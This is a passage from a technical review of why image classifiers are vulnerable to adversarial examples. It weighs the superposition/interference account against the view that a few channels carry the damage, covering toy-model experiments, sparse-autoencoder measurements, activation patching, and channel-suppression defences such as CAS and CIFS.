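An attack might also raise channel 40 without adding anything fuzzy to the photograph of the lemon. Suppose the layer represents fuzz along a direction that partly overlaps with the directions for gravel, moss, knitwear and dozens of other things. An attacker could add a faint trace of each, and together these would produce a strong reading for fuzz. On this view, the weakness comes from how the network stores its features, even if no single feature is fragile in itself. Gorton and Lewis think perturbations look like noise because the attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

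### More features than dimensions

A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network that tolerates some overlap can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Some overlap is unavoidable in common designs. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

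The cost is interference. To find out how strongly feature $j$ is present, a later layer can take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If all directions have length 1, the result is

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference from the other active features, each weighted by its overlap with $v_j$. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the second term is zero.

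Interference is usually small because features are sparse, meaning that any one photograph contains only a few of the things a network can represent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty features each overlap with fuzz by 0.1. A photograph containing two of them at full strength adds 0.2 to the reading for fuzz. If the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each reading and replaces negative results with zero, it removes this interference. An attacker instead activates all fifty features at a strength of 0.1. This change to the features is half as long, measured by $L_2$, as the two ordinary features together, but it adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, and 0.2 remains after the subtraction.

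The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over pixels, with features in place of pixels. Subtracting a constant protects the network against typical interference but not the worst case.

### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network receives four numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and must output the class with the most evidence. The numbers must pass through a layer with only two dimensions, where the classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, so the reading for class 1 is its evidence minus the evidence for class 3, and the reading for class 2 is its evidence minus the evidence for class 4.

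| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Reading before the attack | 1.00 | 0.40 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reading after the attack | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.64 | −0.76 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the attack, so the correct answer is still class 1, but the network now outputs class 2. The attack moved each number by 0.18, which changed class 1's lead over class 2 in the readings from 0.60 to −0.12, a swing of 0.72. Half of that swing came from changes to the evidence for classes 1 and 2, and the other half came from changes to the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which doesn't affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence.

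If the four directions were at right angles to each other, each reading would equal the evidence for its class. Class 1 would still lead by 0.04, so the network would answer correctly. An attacker could change the network's answer only by giving another class more evidence, which would change the correct answer too.

### Networks that learn to overlap their features

Small networks learn such arrangements without any instruction to do so. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it:

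$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\max(0,\;W^{\top}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. One experiment used five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs as in the example above. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon.

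Elhage and colleagues then attacked such networks with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It also closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they estimated as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. Each feature the network keeps has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of squares roughly counts the features. More training data would not remove this weakness, because overlapping the features is the best solution for sparse data, however much there is. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

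Gorton and Lewis studied the same question by training 30 networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, on data of varying sparsity. They mainly used an ordinary gradient attack, whereas Elhage and colleagues had calculated their attacks from the weights. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. One possible reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, which gives an attacker few ways to affect it.

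Next they tested the other direction by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. For data of the same sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. (Their printed formula for this ratio divides by the number of features instead of the number of dimensions, which looks like a mistake.) In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so something else must also affect robustness.

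*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the adversarial training in networks of the same size and found that the networks lowered superposition by dropping features. To see which features were dropped, Elimadi made data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak features represented non-robust ones. At every sparsity tested, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features, even where ordinary training kept all 100.

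The result is clean largely because of the experiment's design. With these settings, the attacker's budget is at least roughly five times the size of an active weak feature, so an attack could swamp any one of them. The experiment also suggests a different reading of Gorton and Lewis's second intervention. If training makes a network robust by discarding features that an attacker can swamp, the drop in superposition may be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

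Attacking these small networks is also easier because the attacker can change each feature directly. The attacker of an image network can change only pixels, and has to find one faint pattern that nudges dozens of features in the right directions at once. Interference explains why these nudges would add up, but not why such a small change to the pixels can produce them. Explaining that may require one of the other views.

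### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation should exploit the overlaps best. Their small networks have two linear layers, $h=W_e x$ and $z=W_d h$. If $w_c$ is the row of $W_d$ that reads the score of class $c$, the lead of a target class $t$ over the true class $s$ is

$$z_t-z_s=(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e x .$$

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes this lead by

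$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta=\delta\cdot g,\qquad g=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

For a perturbation of fixed length $\varepsilon$, the dot product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best perturbation is therefore $\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|$, and it changes the lead by $\varepsilon\|g\|$.

In the four-class example, $w_2-w_1$ is (−1, 1) and $g$ is (−1, 1, 1, −1), which has the same signs as the changes in the table. If the four directions were at right angles to each other, $g$ would be (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the attack would not affect classes 3 and 4.

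PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with cosine similarities of at least 0.92. But in a linear network, $g$ is the gradient of the lead, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should roughly agree whether or not features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

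The controls run by Stevinson and colleagues are better evidence. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and attacks failed because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy.

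| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each row has a possible confounder. Adding classes crowds the layer, but it also makes the task harder, since the two largest of many totals tend to be close together. Comparing the two rows helps separate these effects. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, so the network with more dimensions was far more robust even though its task had more classes.

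The arrangement of features also affects robustness. Stevinson and colleagues compare two arrangements of three classes in two dimensions, both with the first two classes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third is at (1, 1)/√2, an attack from class 1 to class 2 gains nothing from changing the third class's inputs. If it is at (1, −1)/√2, the attack changes those inputs more than any others, and $\|g\|$ rises from 1.41 to 2. An attacker with the same budget can then shift the lead about 40% further, even though both networks have three classes in two dimensions. This could partly explain why Gorton and Lewis's robust networks did better than their amount of superposition predicted.

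### Why attacks might transfer

If the arrangement of features determines the best perturbation, networks with similar arrangements should share adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues found that the training data can push separate networks towards the same arrangement. Networks tend to arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere little with each other. If no features occur together more often than chance, many arrangements are equally good and separate networks can settle on different ones, whereas strong correlations leave fewer good arrangements.

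One experiment compared networks trained from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% did. When all the classes were arranged in a ring, with neighbouring classes often active together, 98% did. The networks' arrangements also became more similar in that order, with correlations of 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

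Stevinson and colleagues also prove that rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged. In these linear networks, such a rotation doesn't change any output, so the rotated network necessarily has the same adversarial examples. More interestingly, they find that correlated data lead separately trained networks to nearly the same solution.

If features overlap in similar ways in different networks, this might also help to explain Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a second network can learn from perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. But if a combination raises the first network's score for "deer" through accidental overlaps, the second network would learn little about deer from it unless both networks had similar overlaps.

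### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

For most image networks, nobody has a list of the features or their directions. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the last step, where each class has a known direction in the weights. They trained vision transformers with an added narrow layer just before the class scores, and varied its width to control how much the class directions overlapped.

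For each successful attack that moved an image from its true class $s$ to a target class $t$, the researchers compared predicted and estimated changes in the other classes' scores. They predicted each change from the overlap between that class's direction and $w_t-w_s$, and used the gradients at the input to estimate how much the perturbation pushed the score. They left out the true and target classes because those scores have to move in any successful attack. In one example, a perturbation that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

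The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The correlation is between the two lists, and the attack is PGD with a limit of 2/255.

| Width of the layer | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

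The correlation falls as the layer widens, as the interference view predicts, and the pattern also appeared in ResNet-50 and in a third design. But some of this follows from the geometry alone. With a width of 2, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so any move that takes the image from "truck" to "car" must shift the other eight scores in a largely predictable way. With a width of 10, the attack can make that change in many more ways, and the scores can move more independently.

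The last column is a bigger problem for the view. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 cut the mean overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Removing the overlap in the small networks removed the adversarial examples, but reducing it here mostly changed which other scores moved during an attack.

Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that adversarial vulnerability isn't simply a result of the network having too little capacity. As they narrowed the layer, accuracy fell on both clean images and images with blur, noise or bad weather, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Their conclusion seems right, but the figures also indicate that overlap between class directions isn't what makes these classifiers vulnerable. Overlap between features in earlier layers might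 still be the cause, but the researchers didn't measure or change that overlap in this experiment.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without a narrow layer, using increasingly strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As the decay increased, the activations varied along fewer directions (from 29 down to 6), and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary training methods may therefore accidentally make networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The higher correlation doesn't establish this, because in the narrow-layer experiment the correlation rose fivefold while accuracy under attack hardly changed.

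### Estimating superposition in ordinary networks

To study the earlier layers, researchers must first estimate the features. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained at different strengths. With the number of features active at once fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

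They treat a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, because an SAE has more features to find in a crowded layer and more chances to confuse them. They add that they can't think of another change to the network that would lower the error. But the error could also fall because the network has fewer features, even if none of them ever overlapped. Suppose a layer has 2,000 dimensions and adversarial training cuts its features from 1,000 to 500, with all of them at right angles before and after. Fewer features would probably be active in each photograph, so an SAE restricted to 32 at a time would make smaller errors. Shi and colleagues also regard such untested confounders as a limit on what the SAE results can establish.

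It is unclear which network Gorton and Lewis studied. They call it ResNet-18, but the widths they give for its four stages, from 256 to 2,048 channels, are those of ResNet-50. ResNet-18's last stage has 512 channels, the number Stevinson and colleagues give.

The counts of active features mentioned earlier also came from these SAEs, and they should rise if an attack exploits interference. In the last stage, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 after FGSM and 351 after PGD. The rise under PGD fits the view well, but the FGSM figure doesn't. FGSM also fools ordinary networks, and if it did so here, it did so without activating noticeably more features. A comparison with harmless noise would help, as it did when Liao and colleagues measured the growth of errors. The counts are also reliable only if an SAE still works properly on attacked images.

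Other measurements conflict with the claim that adversarial training reduces superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weighted SAE features by how much the network uses them. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all SAE activation, their effective number of features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F=4$. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units in the layer. In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

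Bereska and colleagues then applied adversarial training to networks of several designs and sizes. The effective number of features rose by up to a factor of two in tasks with two classes, and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late layers. They propose that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to use fewer.

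Gorton and Lewis's result may be compatible with this, since ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a hard task. But if the measurements are sound, which is uncertain, the simple prediction that more robust networks always have less superposition is wrong. Bereska and colleagues warn that an SAE can split one feature into several, which would inflate the count, and they recommend using their measure only for comparisons. A higher count also doesn't rule out interference as a cause of adversarial examples, because a network could add features in directions that do little harm.

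### Interference without a shortage of room

Something much like interference appears in a theoretical network whose features don't overlap. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analyse a two-layer network that has to give each input one of two labels. Each input is a sum of a few features out of many, with all the feature directions at right angles, and its label depends on the features it contains. They prove that ordinary training produces a network that is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always wrong on attacked ones, even with unlimited training data.

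The cause is in the weights of individual units. After training, many units respond strongly to one feature and very weakly to many others. Allen-Zhu and Li call the weak part a dense mixture. It builds up because each training step moves the weights a little towards features that correlate with the correct label, and almost all features correlate with it weakly.

A hypothetical unit shows why this interference is harmless on ordinary inputs but useful to an attacker. Suppose the unit has a weight of 1 for its own feature and 0.02 for each of 10,000 others. An ordinary input contains ten of the others at a strength of 1, which add 0.2 to the unit's total. An attacker who adds all 10,000 at a strength of 0.005 raises the total by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 1, as much as the unit's own feature would at a strength of 1. The perturbation has an $L_2$ length of only 0.5, half that of a single feature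 at a strength of 1.

The theory also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. In this setting, the mixture depends on the data and the training method, not on the random starting weights. The same perturbation therefore fools all networks trained this way, and it can be calculated without looking at any of them.

As in interference, the sum combines a unit's own feature with small contributions from many others. But here the layer has enough room for all the features. Allen-Zhu and Li chose feature directions at right angles partly to make clear that the mixtures come from gradient descent, not from overlap between the features.

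If crowding is the main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off, since a network of a given size would have to represent fewer features to become robust. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in their setting, adversarial training can make the network correct on almost every input under any perturbation of the same size, while preserving most of each feature. The training mostly removes the dense mixtures, a process they call feature purification. In Elimadi's networks, adversarial training instead dropped the weak features.

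Their experiments on real networks support the theory, though less directly. They applied adversarial training to AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks already trained on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-34, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to over 42%, while most units' weights still pointed in much the same direction as before. So adversarial training seems to adjust existing features more than it replaces them. But similar weights don't establish that the part it removed was a dense mixture. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy from above 80% to somewhere above 65%.

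### Is crowding the cause?

The number of features could confound the correlation that Elhage and colleagues found. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more to manipulate, which could make it more vulnerable even if overlap did no harm. Stevinson and colleagues' controls largely address this for small networks, especially the comparison of eight classes in two dimensions with ten classes in five dimensions. No comparable control exists for the earlier layers of an image classifier.

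Elhage and colleagues' measure of superposition can also give misleading results for ordinary classifiers. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the class scores but doesn't change which class the network picks. Yet the measured number of features per dimension quadruples. The measure works for Elhage and colleagues' networks because they use the same weights to compress and reconstruct their inputs, and have to reproduce them at the right size, which fixes the scale of the weights. Ordinary classifiers need a different measure, and SAEs have the problems already described.

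A third objection comes from a 2022 study in which Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were harder to attack than shallow, wide ones with the same number of weights. If narrow layers crowd their features, the interference view predicts the opposite. Defenders of the view can reply that a deep network doesn't have to represent all its features in every layer, so with the same features and the same total number of units, it might have no more superposition than a wide one. But a narrow layer that passes on the same information must pack more of it into each unit. Neither side has measured the overlaps in the two kinds of network, so the result casts some doubt on the interference view but doesn't refute it.

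Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, and their experiments on small networks establish this about as well as an experiment can. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause.

Superposition is not necessary for a network to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had no hidden layer in which features could overlap, and it still misclassified 99% of the attacked digits. The invented classifier kept its shape and texture measurements separate, but a small change to the texture still fooled it. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers a network with a hidden layer. In all three cases, many weak or fragile clues were enough to cause the vulnerability, without any shortage of dimensions.

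Researchers don't yet know how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in large image networks, and Shi and colleagues conclude the same after reviewing most of this evidence. A good test would reduce the overlap between features in such a network without removing any, and then attack the network. Bereska and colleagues suggest using types of unit that discourage superposition. Shi and colleagues describe another approach, from Kong and colleagues (2026), which splits units into several sparser ones while keeping the total number of non-zero weights the same. Fewer features then share each unit, and accuracy improves. But splitting the units at random worked nearly as well, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating particular features. The improvements Shi and colleagues report are also in accuracy, not robustness.

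## The view that a few units and pathways carry the damage

Some researchers suspect that a small set of channels, neurons or connections carries the error to the output. They accept that an attack changes almost every activation, but they think most of these changes are harmless by-products. In the lemon example, channel 40 might be one of three that matter. If interference causes the error instead, dozens of slightly shifted features contribute to it, and repairing any one of them should do little to correct it.

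The view appeals to engineers because they could repair the responsible units and leave the rest alone. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) looks for such units by estimating each neuron's average causal effect, which is how much the unwanted output changes on average when the neuron's value is set by hand. It rejects gradients as statistical correlations, which is a little unfair, since a gradient is the effect of a very small intervention. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Fujiwara, 2023) ranks neurons by how much of the attack reaches them, which is easier but only identifies neurons that might be responsible.

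### Patching in both directions

Activation patching can test whether a channel carries the damage, either by restoring its clean activations in the attacked run or by inserting its attacked activations into the clean run.

The label either flips or doesn't, so a finer measure helps. Let $\Delta$ be the lead of the true class's logit over the wrong one. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the indirect effect of a component is the lead after patching minus the lead in the corrupted run. Dividing this by the whole difference between the two runs gives the share of the lead that the patch restores:

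$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{attacked}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

Here are some invented logits for the lemon.

| Run | Lemon | Tennis ball | Lead of lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Attacked | 4.0 | 9.0 | −5.0 |
| Attacked, with channel 40 from the clean run | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean, with channel 40 from the attacked run | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

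Restoring channel 40's clean values in the attacked run recovers 5.5 of the 10 points, or 55%, and the label returns to "lemon". Inserting its attacked values into the clean run removes only 3 points, or 30%, and the label stays "lemon". The error therefore depends on channel 40, but channel 40 can't produce it alone. The two shares differ because later units combine channels. For example, one of them might respond to fuzz only when the channel for citrus rind has low activation, which happens in the attacked run but not in the clean one.

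Suppose instead that channel 57 had also risen, and a later unit used whichever of the two channels was higher. Restoring channel 40's clean values in the attacked run would then do nothing, although inserting its attacked values into the clean run could cause the error.

| | Attacked values cause the error in the clean run | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Clean values restore the answer | The channel is enough, and nothing else in the attack replaces it | The channel is needed, but only works together with others |
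| They don't | The channel is enough, but others do the same job | The change is a by-product, or one of many small contributions |

Even the top left result holds for only one image and one attack. It shows where the error passes through, which may not be where it starts. A channel in the ninth layer may only pass on an error that arose in the fifth.

*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) interprets its patching results cautiously. Replacing a whole block's output with its clean values restored the clean prediction every time, which merely confirmed that the patching worked. Replacing the activations of one branch often restored it too. The paper concludes only that clean values at these points can be sufficient to restore the prediction, not that either branch dominates. When an input change had happened to correct a wrong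 answer, patching brought the wrong answer back 68 to 79% of the time, so a patch pulls the output towards the other run's answer whether or not that answer is right.

### Three channels out of sixteen

The most direct evidence for the view comes from Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*. They worked in the attacked-into-clean direction, on the first layer of three convolutional networks. For each image they recorded the first layer's output $h$ on the clean image and $h'$ on the attacked one, chose a set $\Phi$ of channels, and built a mixture:

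$$h^{\Phi}_i=\begin{cases}h'_i & \text{if } i\in\Phi\\ h_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They fed the mixture to the rest of the network and recorded how far the logits moved and whether the label changed. They used only images that the networks classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They attacked with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and limited the perturbations to 8/255 for the photographs and 0.30 for the digits.

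| Network and images | Channels in the first layer | Channels replaced | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | 19 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | 98 points |
| EfficientNetV2, Imagenette (a small part of ImageNet) | 32 | 4 | More than 50 points |

Sixteen channels allow 560 sets of three, and most of these sets did little harm. The most harmful sets consisted of the channels that did the most damage alone. In a small network that told 3s from 7s, however, the predicted label did not change until the attack had corrupted nearly half of the channels.

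These effects are large, but mixing clean and attacked channels produces activations that no image could produce. The first convolution in the standard ResNet-20 turns 3,072 input values into 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 outputs, so most combinations of outputs correspond to no image. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this kind of problem. The weak sets serve as a control for it, because if unnatural mixtures were enough to cause large effects, almost any three channels should have done so.

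A more important limitation is that Coppola and Lee did not run a control where they inserted the same three channels from an image with random noise the same size as the adversarial perturbation. If that also made the network fail, the channels would be sensitive to perturbations in general, with no special role in attacks.

The same channels ranked highest under two other attacks, Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs. But under these attacks, accuracy collapsed only when Coppola and Lee replaced almost all of the channels. They infer that different algorithms disturb the internal representation in very different ways. A simpler explanation may be that both attacks search for the smallest change that works, so leaving out any substantial part of it restores the right answer. Auto-PGD uses its whole perturbation budget, so a fraction of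 its effect is still enough to cause an error. If so, the finding that three channels carry the damage partly reflects how far Auto-PGD's perturbation exceeds what is needed to fool the network.

Their runs also include the reverse test, though they don't discuss it. Restoring the clean values of the worst three first-layer channels in the attacked run gives the same mixture as inserting the attacked values of the other thirteen into the clean run, and on CIFAR-10 they tried every possible set of channels. If those thirteen also break the network on their own, the damage is redundant, and repairing the worst three won't stop the attack.

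Coppola and Lee found that the more harmful channels tend to have larger kernels (the grids of weights that make up a filter), as measured by the $L_2$ norm. They explain this by saying that bigger weights enlarge the noise, but bigger weights enlarge the picture's own signal just as much. In the usual ResNet design, the convolution is also followed by batch normalisation, which cancels any overall scaling, so doubling a kernel would leave the network's behaviour unchanged once the stored averages had updated. Large kernels may well mark the channels the network relies on most, but their size is very unlikely to be the cause of the harm. The plots behind the correlation also show each channel many times, once for each number of channels replaced, so CIFAR-10 provides only sixteen independent cases.

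A first layer with only sixteen channels gives an error few paths to take, so what holds there may not hold in later layers. Gorton and Lewis found that PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage of their network, and Islam and colleagues found affected neurons spread widely through the middle layers of a vision transformer. An error could enter through a few channels and spread widely by the later layers.

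### Following the path to a wrong answer

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents AEVis, a tool meant to follow the error through the whole network. The researchers built it with help from experts on a team that had won two attack competitions. One expert wanted to know whether the clean and attacked runs separate at a few critical "diverging points" or drift apart gradually, layer by layer.

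AEVis extracts a datapath, the group of neurons and connections responsible for a prediction. If $p(x)$ is the network's prediction for image $x$, and $p(x;N_s)$ is its prediction when only the neurons in the set $N_s$ contribute, the critical neurons are

$$N^{*}=\arg\min_{N_s\subseteq N}\ \big(p(x)-p(x;N_s)\big)^2+\lambda|N_s|^2 .$$

The first term keeps the prediction the same, and the second keeps the set small. Nobody can search all subsets of millions of neurons, so Liu and colleagues treat each layer separately, choose whole channels, and allow a channel to be partly in the set. They also estimate the effect of removing channel $j$ as its activations times the slope of the prediction with respect to them, $a_j\cdot\partial p/\partial a_j$.

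The slope affects which channels are selected. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active channel detected balls, which have nothing to do with the label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this channel had an activation of 9 and a slope of 0.001, while a channel for dogs' heads had 4 and 0.05. Their scores would be 0.009 and 0.2, so the datapath would include the head channel and leave out the ball channel. One selected channel was puzzling until Liu and colleagues loaded more sheepdog images and saw that it responded to the white stripe between the dogs' eyes.

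AEVis plots how similar a network's activations for clean and attacked images are at each layer. The user picks a layer where the activations diverge and inspects its channels. In the main example, the network labelled attacked pandas as monkeys. A channel that normally responded to the panda's ears did not, and a later channel for the panda's face then failed too. The network also detected a monkey's face in the top right corner of one picture. Xu and colleagues would call the failure of the panda channels suppression and the detection of a monkey's face promotion.

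Liu and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that the missing ears are the root cause, as they claim. They found the channel by inspection and didn't restore it in the attacked run to see whether the face, and then the label, came back. Redundancy can also make the extraction method unreliable, because two channels that do the same job may both get low scores. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a revised version of the tool and tests the extraction method quantitatively, but its explanation of attacks still rests on a case study with an expert.

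*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared clean images with attacked copies and with harmlessly transformed ones, and measured the change at every layer. Under attack, the change tended to jump at a few transitions between layers rather than grow evenly. This supports the idea that some depths in the network are critical, but it doesn't narrow the search to a few units, because a jump at one layer could involve all of its channels.

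### Suppressing the channels that attacks switch on

If harmful channels can be identified, turning them down should help. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, counted how often each of the 512 channels in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was active. They averaged each channel over the image and counted it as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest value. Clean images of one class used some channels often and others rarely. Images attacked with PGD frequently activated the rarely used channels and activated the commonly used ones less. Adversarial training reduced this difference between clean and attacked images, but roughly 150 rarely used channels still responded too often.

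This finding doesn't fit the view well. A hundred and fifty channels out of 512 is not a small set, and more uniform activation means the attack's effect is spread out. Because the threshold is low, even very faint activations count. Bai and colleagues nonetheless regard these channels as redundant and non-robust, and they designed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) to reduce their activation.

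CAS adds a small auxiliary classifier to a layer. The classifier learns a weight $M_{k,c}$ for each channel $k$ and class $c$, and the module multiplies each channel by its weight before passing it on:

$$\tilde h_k=M_{k,c}\,h_k .$$

During training, $c$ is the correct class. In use, the correct class is unknown, so the module uses the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts. An attacker who can change that prediction can make the module strengthen the attack. Suppose the weights for "lemon" are 1.2 for rind and 0.1 for fuzz, and those for "tennis ball" are the reverse. On a clean lemon, the module turns fuzz down. If the attacker makes the auxiliary classifier predict "tennis ball", the module turns fuzz up and rind down.

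Bai and colleagues attacked the module directly, and it held up in their tests. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, used a stronger attack that could vary the weight given to the auxiliary classifier and the final output, and they reported results for the most damaging choice. Both groups adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of strong attacks.

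| Test | Adversarial training | With CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, clean images | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| Bai and colleagues, 20 PGD steps | 46.5% | 48.9% |
| Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| Yan and colleagues, clean images | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Yan and colleagues, 20 PGD steps | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Yan and colleagues, 100 PGD steps | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| Yan and colleagues, AutoAttack | 44.0% | 42.7% |

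When Yan and colleagues aimed 20 steps of PGD only at the final output, the network with CAS was 88.5% accurate, higher than on clean images. A working attack would not raise accuracy, so the module had made the final output's gradient useless to the attacker. When they aimed the attack at the module alone, accuracy fell to 45.3%.

The two AutoAttack results conflict. Each group trained its own networks and ran a different selection of AutoAttack's attacks. Bai and colleagues' gain also shrank to 0.8 points when they tested each network's best checkpoint from training instead of its last. By either result, suppressing these channels made little difference to robustness.

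Yan and colleagues proposed a rival method, CIFS. They think CAS fails because it doesn't reliably suppress the channels that count against the true class. CIFS calculates each channel's relevance from gradients and uses the two most likely classes, because the true class often still ranks second after an attack. It raised accuracy under 100 PGD steps from 44.7% to 48.7%, and under AutoAttack from 44.0% to 46.2%. But at each network's best point in training, PGD accuracy was 49.5% without CIFS and 49.8% with it, and in a larger network the unmodified version did better. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from less overfitting late in training. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) proposes scaling single activations instead, because a whole channel may be too coarse a unit.

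The main practical difficulty for this view is that an attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that repairing a single layer raised accuracy on attacked inputs by about 55 points on average and by up to 77, with early layers giving the largest gains. As with the damping by Islam and colleagues, gains like these count for much less if the attacker can't recompute the perturbation for the changed network. For Coppola and Lee's network, a fair test would hold the three worst channels at their clean values while PGD searched for a new perturbation. Accuracy would stay high if those channels really were the weak point, but would fall again if they were only the easiest route for the attack.

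### Information that the network doesn't use

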